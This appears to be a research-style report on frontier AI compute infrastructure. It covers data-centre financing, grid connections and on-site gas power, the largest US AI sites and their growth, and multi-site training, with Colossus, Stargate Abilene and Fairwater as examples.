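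A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks to buy TPU systems with more than 1 GW of capacity, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders have a claim on the hardware, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from TPU sales, covers most of any remaining loss, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

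Broadcom's guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing. Lenders charge 5.75% on the $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The guarantee explains only part of this gap, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. It therefore saves at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options.

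These contracts make leaving more expensive. If a new rule led Anthropic to move its training abroad in the third year of a lease, the company would still have to pay for the American chips. It could use them for inference or rent them out, as SpaceX now does with part of its capacity, so the loss would be smaller than the remaining payments. A developer choosing a site for its next cluster has no such commitment and would be much easier to influence.

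Lenders seem to care more about the tenant than the location. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave told The Information that capital markets will always finance a project that has a contract with a creditworthy customer. CoreWeave borrows against such contracts, so Robbins has an interest in sounding confident. But if he is broadly right, the same tenant and guarantor could raise money for a site in another country, perhaps at a slightly higher interest rate.

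### Whether money or hardware sets the limit

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The timing is good evidence, since lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But this is a single case, and it depended on guarantees from two companies that benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. One of them, Google, is on course to spend more than its operating cash flow from early 2027. If guarantors become more cautious, developers with little revenue will be the first to have trouble borrowing.

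Chips were the tighter limit in 2023 and may be again. The five developers in the table above used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the world's total. For now, a developer with enough money can expand by outbidding other users for existing chips. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers could soon take up most of these chips, after which they could expand only as fast as factories make new ones.

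Chips also need a building with electricity, which takes time to get even with plenty of money. Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several site developers at once because each developer already had a large power connection, permits and a construction programme under way.

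## 2024 and 2025: building where electricity comes soonest

The leading data centres of mid-2024 held about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Epoch AI. At that size, the power connection became the hardest part of a training site to obtain. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, an article from March 2024, gives the figures for converting chips into megawatts. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. Its share of the other parts of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors, adds about 575 watts, and the cluster's storage and network bring the total to 1,389 watts per chip. For 100,000 chips:

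IT power = 100,000 × 1,389 W ≈ 139 MW

Facility power = 139 MW × 1.3 ≈ 180 MW

The factor of 1.3 is Epoch AI's typical ratio between the two measures. A site of this size uses about as much electricity as 180,000 American homes. Its IT power is nearly three times that of the Iowa building where OpenAI probably trained GPT-3.5.

The shortage took a while to appear. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their electricity in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. But the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Few existing campuses had enough spare power to match it, and developers began to choose sites by time to power, the time from a project's approval until its first chips run.

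### How a data centre gets a grid connection

In the United States, a developer starts by asking the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Because a request costs little to file, many developers file requests for the same project with several utilities. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and for 68% of them the applicant did not control the land. Pandey and colleagues estimate that requests across the country total roughly a terawatt, about as much as all American power stations can generate.

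The utility and the regional grid operator then study each request. Supply and demand on a grid have to match every second, so engineers check whether the new customer could overload a line or destabilise the network. Training clusters are harder to accommodate because their chips speed up and pause together. A Google chart reproduced by SemiAnalysis shows power swings of about 15 MW at an AI data centre, against 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data centre. In some places the network changes so fast that a study is out of date before the engineers finish it.

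If the study shows that lines or substations are too small, the utility has to enlarge them. Utilities increasingly expect the customer to cover the financial risk with deposits, letters of credit or a contract to pay for the power whether or not the site uses it. OpenAI promised in January 2026 to pay for the energy infrastructure that its Stargate sites need, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026). New long-distance lines are the slowest upgrade. The United States built an average of 700 miles of them a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016.

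The site next needs transformers, which reduce the transmission line's high voltage to a level it can use. Manufacturers build large ones to order, and the United States imports most of them. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the average wait in North America at more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic. Some buyers wait five years. The utility can energise the connection only when the transformers and high-voltage switches are in place, and the customer then increases its load in agreed steps.

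Delays late in this process are common. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get the equipment. In many cases the utility pays no penalty.

Power stations wait in a different queue, and their waiting times are much longer. In 2024, new generating projects of more than 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months for approval of their connection request, and another 35 months to begin operating. The second wait was 11 months for projects completed in 2007. In PJM, the largest American grid, projects totalling about 24 GW have fallen through since 2020 even after signing connection agreements, mostly because of problems with permits, late equipment or financing.

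A large consumer typically waits one to three years for a grid connection, although the wait can reach seven in Northern Virginia, where data centres are densely concentrated. A consumer's wait is shorter than a new power station's because the consumer needs only wires and transformers, as long as existing power stations have output to spare. Once they don't, the consumer has to wait for someone to build a new power station and get it through the longer queue.

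### Colossus in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI skipped most of these steps. In 2024 it put its first large cluster, Colossus, into a former Electrolux factory in south-west Memphis, according to Tennessee Lookout (2025). xAI probably chose the factory mainly because it was already built. It reused an existing building again in March 2025, when it bought a warehouse in the city for Colossus 2. By August that site had about 200 MW of cooling equipment. According to SemiAnalysis, similar capacity took 15 months at Abilene, which was built on undeveloped land.

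At the first site, xAI had 100,000 chips in place within four months. It got the electricity by burning gas next to the building. Because new turbines had a long waiting list, xAI rented 16 MW units, made by a Caterpillar subsidiary, from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. These can travel on ordinary lorries and be installed in weeks. It also brought in 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 chips would need only about eleven of the turbines at full output. The plant kept growing as xAI doubled the number of chips.

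The chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, and the vibration wore out the turbines' shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the jumps. But it saved money on backup by doing without the diesel generators that normally protect a data centre, since a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut.

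The turbines started running before xAI had an air permit for them. More than 30 operated under a 364-day rule for temporary equipment, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 permanent turbines, which the local chamber of commerce described to WREG, a television station, as secondary emergency backup. Two weeks later the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP (2025) and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green. They argued that the county's treatment of the temporary turbines broke the Clean Air Act and, if allowed to stand, would let anyone install any number of turbines without written approval, public notice or pollution controls.

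The county's Air Pollution Control Board heard the case on 15 December 2025 and dismissed the appeal after seven hours by six votes to one, the Memphis Flyer reported. Board members were still sceptical of the turbines and suggested that the policy might change, according to The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid* (2025). xAI told WREG that it had already decommissioned every temporary turbine at the site. Colossus has since moved to the grid, and its remaining generators serve as backup.

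The dispute did not stop Colossus, which was already the world's largest known cluster four months before the county issued the permit. xAI had used the temporary turbines for as long as it needed them. This option may be disappearing. In January 2026 a federal rule confirmed that an exemption for portable engines does not cover turbines of this size. xAI had put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, and in April 2026 the NAACP (2026) sued over 27 turbines there that had no permit. In October a court refused to dismiss the case, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation.

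### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion programme to build data centres for OpenAI, with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as its main partners. The first site is in Abilene, in west Texas, where the developer Crusoe started from bare ground but part of the electricity supply was already in place. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates a 200 MW substation beside the campus to 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the first building. A working substation was a major advantage in Texas at that time, because customers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, approved just over one gigawatt in all of 2025.

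Texas also made it easy to generate power from gas. Holbrook and colleagues attribute the state's large share of on-site plants to cheap fuel, simpler permits and quick pipeline approval, which for developers within the state comes mainly from one agency, the Texas Railroad Commission. Crusoe applied to build its own gas line to the Abilene plant. West Texas also has plenty of wind power, which provides part of the site's grid supply.

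Crews began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, and Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025. This matches the 13 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for energising the first phase of 147 MW. The first building was fully operational around late September, 16 months after clearing began. Neither count includes the time it took to obtain the substation, and a developer who copied Abilene on land without one would probably have needed much longer.

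Crusoe installed ten gas turbines, with a combined capacity of 360 MW, next to the second building to supplement grid power. Five were in place by September 2025, and by March 2026 the plant looked complete from above. Epoch AI considers the 200 MW substation large enough for the first two buildings, but it also estimates their peak demand at 147 MW each, or 294 MW together, so at full load they would have needed the turbines too. In April 2026 the campus was running on both grid and turbine power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

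A second, 1 GW substation was almost finished in January 2026 and looked complete in July. The two substations together can supply about 1.2 GW, roughly the estimated peak demand of all eight buildings. From then on, the turbines could serve as backup. Engineers call this bridge power because the gas plant powers the site only until the grid connection is ready.

### Gas plants at the data centre

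On-site power was still unusual in this period. Pandey and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power, a slight overstatement given Abilene's turbines. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of 2026. Both groups work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on power equipment, so its market forecasts deserve more caution than its descriptions of particular plants.

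A developer can choose among several kinds of generator. The prices below are Pandey and colleagues' estimates from December 2025, when both prices and waiting times were rising.

| Generator | Output of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | Usually 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
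| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install |

At $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, Abilene's 360 MW plant would have cost between $540 million and $720 million, about 2% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole campus. A site that never connects to the grid has to spend much more, because it needs spare machines. In one of Pandey and colleagues' examples, a data centre that draws 200 MW has 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 run at about 80% of capacity, and the other three are spares for breakdowns and maintenance. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a permanent off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, while Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a data centre cost $44 billion per gigawatt in total.

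On-site electricity also costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power in most places, since small turbines are inefficient and the owner has to maintain them. Most operators therefore plan to switch to the grid when they can.

Air permits limit the size of a gas plant. Federal law requires a full review, with modelling and public comment, if a gas turbine plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. At an emission rate of 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plant running all year reaches that threshold at about 259 MW, according to Holbrook and colleagues. In areas with poor air, the threshold can be a tenth as high. A developer can avoid the review by accepting a legal limit on running hours, but regulators want proof that the limit is realistic. In New Mexico, Oracle's partners applied for an emissions cap only 1.1 tons below the threshold. State officials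 judged the cap unenforceable, and the developer eventually replaced the turbines in its plans with fuel cells, which emit far less.

Fuel supply and equipment also limit how quickly developers can generate their own power. A nearby pipeline helps only if its owner will guarantee delivery at the required pressure, and a new branch line can take more than a year. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers of large turbines, is sold out through 2028. Developers have turned to piston engines and modified aircraft engines, but as orders for these engines pile up, avoiding the grid saves less time.

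### Why the date matters more than the price

In early 2024, SemiAnalysis still expected developers to look for abundant, cheap electricity. By the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues reported that the generator supplier who could promise the earliest credible date usually won the contract, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. The cost of the 100,000-chip cluster described above helps explain the change.

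Under SemiAnalysis's assumptions, the cluster would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $100 million at the average American price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Epoch AI's average construction cost, the data centre and its chips would cost about $6 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add less than 2% of that amount to each year's costs. By contrast, Pandey and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay to a 200 MW site would cost its owner at least $1 billion in revenue. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that with power available "you're going to get demand, whatever the power costs".

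A developer whose connection is late could also lose its place in the queue for Nvidia's chips. If the company trains its own models, a late cluster also delays those models, while competitors use theirs to win customers.

Developers put speed ahead of cheap electricity because each chip earns a lot of revenue. If customers paid less for AI, cheap electricity would become attractive again. While revenue stays high, a rule that delays a permit for a year can do more to drive a developer elsewhere than a tax on its electricity.

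### Is the United States running short of power?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else does. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power stations commit, years ahead, to be available when demand is highest. In the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, commitments fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM requires, according to PJM (2026). That is about 4% of the requirement, or the demand of nearly six campuses the size of Abilene. The previous auction was the first in PJM's history to fall short, by about 6,500 MW.

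Data centres are the main reason. According to PJM (2025), they accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW rise in forecast peak demand before the earlier auction. Utility Dive reported that the July auction attracted only about 525 MW of new generating capacity, even though the price reached its legal maximum of $325 per megawatt per day.

The price cap, which PJM agreed with the governors of its states, may have contributed to the shortfall. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges that such a cap can reduce investment. But in the earlier auction the cap excluded only about 810 MW of offers, according to PJM's inquiry into the shortfall. That is an eighth of the missing capacity, although it leaves out any power stations that nobody proposed because of the cap. A higher price would also do little to discourage data centres. At $325 a day, a megawatt of capacity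 costs about $119,000 a year, roughly 1% of the revenue that Pandey and colleagues expect an AI data centre to earn from it.

The opposing case is that grids have to cover the worst hours of the year, so they have spare capacity in most of the others. In a 2024 reply to the LessWrong forum post *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, a reader noted that American power stations could generate more than 1,000 GW but averaged about 500 GW. A data centre willing to shut down at rare peaks could use the difference without any new power stations. Epoch AI also argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

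Despite the shortfall, PJM still expects reserves of 14.7% above peak demand, against a target of about 20%. It says the gap increases the risk of shortages but does not necessarily mean that customers will lose power. Stu Bresler, a PJM official, told Utility Dive there were signs that the earlier shortfall would shrink before it took effect in June 2027.

The disagreement is largely about whether data centres will switch off when asked, and there is some evidence that they will. In Texas, ERCOT reports two arrangements, approved by May 2026, in which data centres draw on existing power stations and must cut their consumption or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an order. Many of Meta's own AI data centres are designed to run only 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours a year without power. PJM is planning rules under which data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to cut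 their demand when the grid is under strain. But the 88 hours have to cover all kinds of failure, and a customer that earns far more from its chips than it pays for power will resist using them up to help the grid.

The other dispute is over how quickly demand will grow. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, forecast that AI would need more than 50 GW by 2030, which would be just over 5% of American generating capacity, according to S&P Global. That forecast now seems too low. Epoch AI put AI data centres worldwide at about 30 GW in late 2025, and on the country shares given earlier, more than 20 GW of that would be American. Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 GW of new American data centres in 2026 alone, while the grid gains only about 15 GW a year that operators can count on at peak times. If they are right, spare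 off-peak capacity will help for a few years at most, and developers will have to generate much of their own power.

So far, the shortage has moved projects within the United States more than out of it. Three of the seven American Stargate sites are in Texas, and at least three of the seven have on-site gas power in use or planned. The sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio are meant to draw on the grid, and the Ohio site, the smallest, can use a substation that already serves the factory there.

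## 2025 and 2026: gigawatt sites, and runs spread over several of them

By the end of 2026, the search for electricity had spread the largest AI sites across the United States. The five largest were in different states and had different owners. Together they had about 4.4 GW of IT power, 28% of the total at the 99 sites Epoch AI was tracking worldwide on 30 November.

All figures in the table are megawatts of IT power. The "confirmed" column counts only buildings that a company has said are running or that drone images show running. The "estimated" column gives Epoch AI's figure for the whole site on the date shown. That figure sometimes depends on how long similar buildings took to start up.

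| Site | Chip owner | User | Confirmed | Estimated | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 490 (April 2026) | 1,246 (30 Nov 2026) | 1,531 (Feb 2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 398 (Oct 2025) | 1,037 (19 Oct 2026) | 1,925 (March 2028) |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 618 (10 Sept 2026) | 824 (1 Nov 2026) | No further growth |
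| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 471 (31 Aug 2026) | 676 (30 Nov 2026) | 1,022 (July 2028) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 321 (Oct 2025) | 636 (14 June 2026) | No further growth |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Mount Pleasant | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 (16 April 2026) | 369 (25 July 2026) | 2,263 (May 2028) |
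| Google Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | 368 (8 Sept 2026) | 368 (8 Sept 2026) | No further growth |
| Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | – | 340 (15 June 2026) | – |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | – | 333 (17 Sept 2026) | – |
| Google Columbus, Ohio | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | – | 303 (3 Sept 2026) | 386 (third quarter of 2027) |

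The ranking depends on how much estimation one accepts. If only confirmed power counted, Abilene would come first and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* cites an October 2025 interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running there. For later buildings, Epoch mostly assumes that each starts up some months after its roof is finished. Amazon has little reason to leave finished buildings idle, so the estimate is probably not far off, but more than 60% of the power attributed to the site depends on it.

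Colossus 2 became the largest AI data center by power capacity only at the end of November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from early November, still ranked New Carlisle first. Colossus 2's lead is smaller than the usual error in these estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 MW in August, based partly on a filing that its parent company, SpaceX, made before listing its shares. The filing describes two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more.

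Meta's Prometheus site combines leased buildings, ordinary data centres and weatherproof tents along an Ohio business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes an infrared drone video from August that showed warm roof vents on four of six tents. At the gas plant beside them, turbines with 69% of the plant's capacity were running, which agrees well with the video. The observations show how closely Meta's expansion follows its power supply, because each group of six tents has to wait for its own gas plant.

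In Georgia, Microsoft instead chose a site near Atlanta for its reliable grid supply, which let it do without on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Epoch AI infers in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* that the site "likely provides training compute for OpenAI". In Wisconsin, one of eleven planned buildings was running by summer 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had two and a half times the Wisconsin site's capacity in June. That month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the Wisconsin site home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer", as quoted in w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). His description could hold only under a narrower definition, such as a single cluster on one network.

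Google ranks low because it spreads its chips over many campuses of medium size. Its largest tracked site is in Oklahoma, where drone images of turning fans confirmed a new building in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)*. The two Google sites in the Columbus area together have 636 MW, the same as Fairwater Atlanta (Epoch AI, *Google New Albany* and *Google Columbus*). Epoch AI normally counts buildings more than about 10 km apart as separate sites, so its ranking understates Google's capacity in one area.

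### How far to trust the projections

Epoch AI expects five sites to have more than 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2028: Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, a Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. The last two were not running in late 2026.

Several earlier projections have slipped. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have about a million H100-equivalents by October, but the site had 536,000 at the end of August and an estimated 770,000 at the end of November. The same forecast had an Amazon site in Mississippi reaching 510,000 by September 2026. A month later, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* projected that the site would reach that size in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027. The site is now projected to reach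 about 2.7 GW, including cooling, half a year after that.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had intended to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up a 900 MW project next door. Only SpaceX seems to be raising its forecasts sharply. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel of SemiAnalysis (2026) count 3.6 GW under construction for the company at several sites and report that it hopes to add about 13 GW in 2027, nearly as much as the IT power of all 99 tracked sites. They had identified sites for only about 9 GW of the total.

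### Record holders since 2024

The table below follows Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis, updated with its later estimates. In that analysis, Prometheus also held the record twice in spring 2026, but Epoch AI has since lowered its figures for the site. On the new figures, Prometheus was smaller than New Carlisle throughout the period, so the table leaves it out.

| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents |
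|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

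Epoch AI fitted a trend to the record holders up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The revisions hardly change that, since an increase from 100,000 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in November 2026 is also a doubling about every seven months. When Epoch varied the sizes and dates at random to allow for errors, the results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

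Computing capacity has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 1 has about 810 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 about 1,180. A developer that cannot get more power at a site can still add computing capacity there by replacing old chips, though this is expensive.

Every record holder has been in the United States, and most held the lead for only a few months. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

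### Which model came from which site

As sites have grown, it has become harder to tell which one trained a given model. In 2022 a single run could occupy most of a building. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by December 2025. One such run a month would take about 17,000 H100-equivalents and 14 MW. A developer could therefore train a model of that size on a small part of almost any site, and most of the work at a large site may be experiments or inference.

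Epoch AI's pages on the largest sites list who uses each site but not which models were trained there. Dates are more useful for this, because they rule out any building that was not yet running when a model was trained.

| Models | Evidence about the site | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | xAI named Colossus | Stated |
| Later Grok models | Colossus 2 is the company's largest site, but it shares the site | Inferred |
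| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI said it used several data centres | Unknown |
| GPT-5, first version | Dates rule out Abilene and both Fairwater sites | Unknown |
| Later GPT-5 versions and GPT-6 | Abilene and the two Fairwater sites all fit | Unknown |
| Claude models since late 2025 | New Carlisle is the largest site Anthropic is known to have used throughout | Inferred, weakly |
| Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 | Google said it used several data centres | Unknown |
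| Later Gemini models | Google has more than a dozen candidate campuses | Unknown |
| Muse | Prometheus is Meta's largest known site | Inferred, weakly |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before the first building at Abilene was fully running and before Fairwater Atlanta opened. The most likely training sites are Microsoft's older campuses. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of two large ones, Project Osmium in Iowa and a campus in Goodyear, Arizona, which had about 210,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025. GPT-4.5 may also have been trained at these campuses, although Epoch AI records only 58,000 H100-equivalents at Goodyear in January 2025, a month before its release.

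It is unclear where OpenAI trained the GPT-6 models, released in 2026, because there are several candidate sites. By the end of May, Abilene had an estimated 412 MW, Fairwater Atlanta 321 MW and Fairwater Wisconsin 369 MW. OpenAI may have used one of them, or several for different stages of the work. Abilene is slightly more likely because it is the only one of the three with OpenAI listed as its sole user.

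Anthropic's position is similar, but its sites contain different kinds of chip. New Carlisle and the Mississippi site use Amazon's Trainium, and the Colossus sites use Nvidia chips. Lake Mariner in New York grew from 42 MW to 210 MW of Google's TPUs on 31 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A single run probably stays on one type of chip, because adapting code to another takes work. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, a month before the estimated start of the first buildings at New Carlisle, so Anthropic must have trained it elsewhere. New Carlisle is a reasonable guess for where it trained later Claude models.

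There is little evidence of where Meta trained its Muse models, the first of which it released in 2026. In January of that year, Prometheus had about 419,000 H100-equivalents, far more than any other Meta site in the database. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta was using about a million in total at the end of 2025, so most of its computing capacity was elsewhere.

### What has to cross between two sites

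Multi-site training uses several data centres for a single run. On Epoch AI's July estimates, Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Had a developer trained one model across both sites, they would have formed the largest cluster in the world that month.

Each site holds a complete copy of the model, spread over its own chips. At each step, the system gives about 63% of the next batch of text to Atlanta and 37% to Wisconsin, in proportion to their capacity, so that they finish together. Each chip computes a gradient, a list of the changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on the text it was given. Each site adds up its gradients over its internal network and sends only the total to the other, so that both can make the same change to their copies.

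The amount of data depends on the number of parameters and on how many bytes the system uses for each. For a model with two trillion parameters at two bytes each:

Data per exchange = 2 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes = 32 terabits

Time per exchange = 32 terabits ÷ link speed

A link of 100 terabits a second moves this in 0.32 seconds, and a link of 1 terabit a second takes 32 seconds. The acceptable delay depends on the length of a training step. The table assumes that each step takes 10 seconds, or nearly 800,000 steps in a 90-day run, and that the chips wait during the transfer.

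| Link speed (terabits a second) | Time per exchange | Added time, exchange at every step | Added time, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 seconds | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 3.2 seconds | 32% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 32 seconds | 320% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 5 minutes | 3,200% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 53 minutes | 32,000% | 64% |

With more than two sites, each has to send more data than it would with two, but never more than twice as much if the exchange is well organised. Developers can shrink the transfer by using fewer bits per number. They can also let the chips start the next step while the data travel, so that they spend less time waiting. But a shorter step needs a faster link.

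Distance adds very little delay to this kind of exchange. Light in fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km, and the two Fairwater sites are about 1,070 km apart in a straight line. Even over 10,000 km the delay would be 50 milliseconds, or 0.5% of a 10-second step.

Splitting a run between sites works because so little of the traffic has to leave each site. The chips that share one copy of the model have to exchange partial results many times as the text passes through the model's layers and again on the way back. If a developer split each layer between Georgia and Wisconsin, 400 messages in sequence would take two seconds for one small portion of a step, and a step contains many such portions. Microsoft built the Fairwater data centres with two storeys partly to shorten the cables between racks. Each chip there has an 800-gigabit connection to the site's network, so a 100-terabit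 link to another state could carry only as much as the connections of 125 chips.

### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have done

Google was the first of the three to describe multi-site training of a leading model. Its December 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0 said that it had combined groups of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres, over a network fast enough to keep them all synchronised. Google gave a similar account of Gemini 2.5 in 2025, with groups of 8,960 newer chips. It did not name the sites. Its three campuses in and around Omaha, on both sides of the Nebraska-Iowa border, together had about 237,000 H100-equivalents in mid-June 2025, compared with 200,000 at Colossus 1, the largest single site at the time. A run across the three campuses would explain how Google kept up without a record-breaking campus, but there is no proof that such a run took place.

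When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model in several data centres at the same time. It did not say which ones or how many chips it had used.

Microsoft has described its network in more detail than Google or OpenAI, but it has not described a training run that used several sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an article from November 2025, announced that dedicated fibre joined the two Fairwater sites and that the network would let several sites work on one job. Microsoft had laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". He may have meant the problem at Fairwater's scale, since Google and OpenAI had already described multi-site runs. The article does not give the speed of the link or name a model that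 Microsoft or OpenAI had trained across sites.

The timing is another reason to doubt the announcement. Based on a Microsoft post, Epoch AI dates the first working building in Wisconsin to April 2026, so the two sites could not have shared a large run in 2025. Older Microsoft machines on the network may have worked with Atlanta before then.

Microsoft's explanation for building so far apart is more convincing. It says it put the second site in Georgia because land and power were available there, and because one site could no longer supply what the largest runs would need.

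Sites can share a run without exchanging gradients at every step. Microsoft lists several kinds of work that now go into a model, including initial training on a large body of text, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. Copies of the model can make those attempts almost anywhere. An ordinary long-distance link is enough for this, because the copies send back text and scores, which are small, and the main site sends out new parameters only from time to time. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes a system that assigns each phase to a site according to the speed and delay that phase can tolerate.

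Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. The statements from Google and OpenAI are consistent with this only if their combined clusters were smaller than the largest single site of the time, which is possible because neither company gave a total. Either way, the public evidence that a run has spanned two of today's biggest sites is weak.

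### Slower links, and borders

Researchers have also tried to train models while sending much less data between sites. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then shares the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update their copies with the result, and repeat. With eight groups of chips that exchanged data every 500 steps, the team matched the quality of ordinary training on models of up to 400 million parameters.

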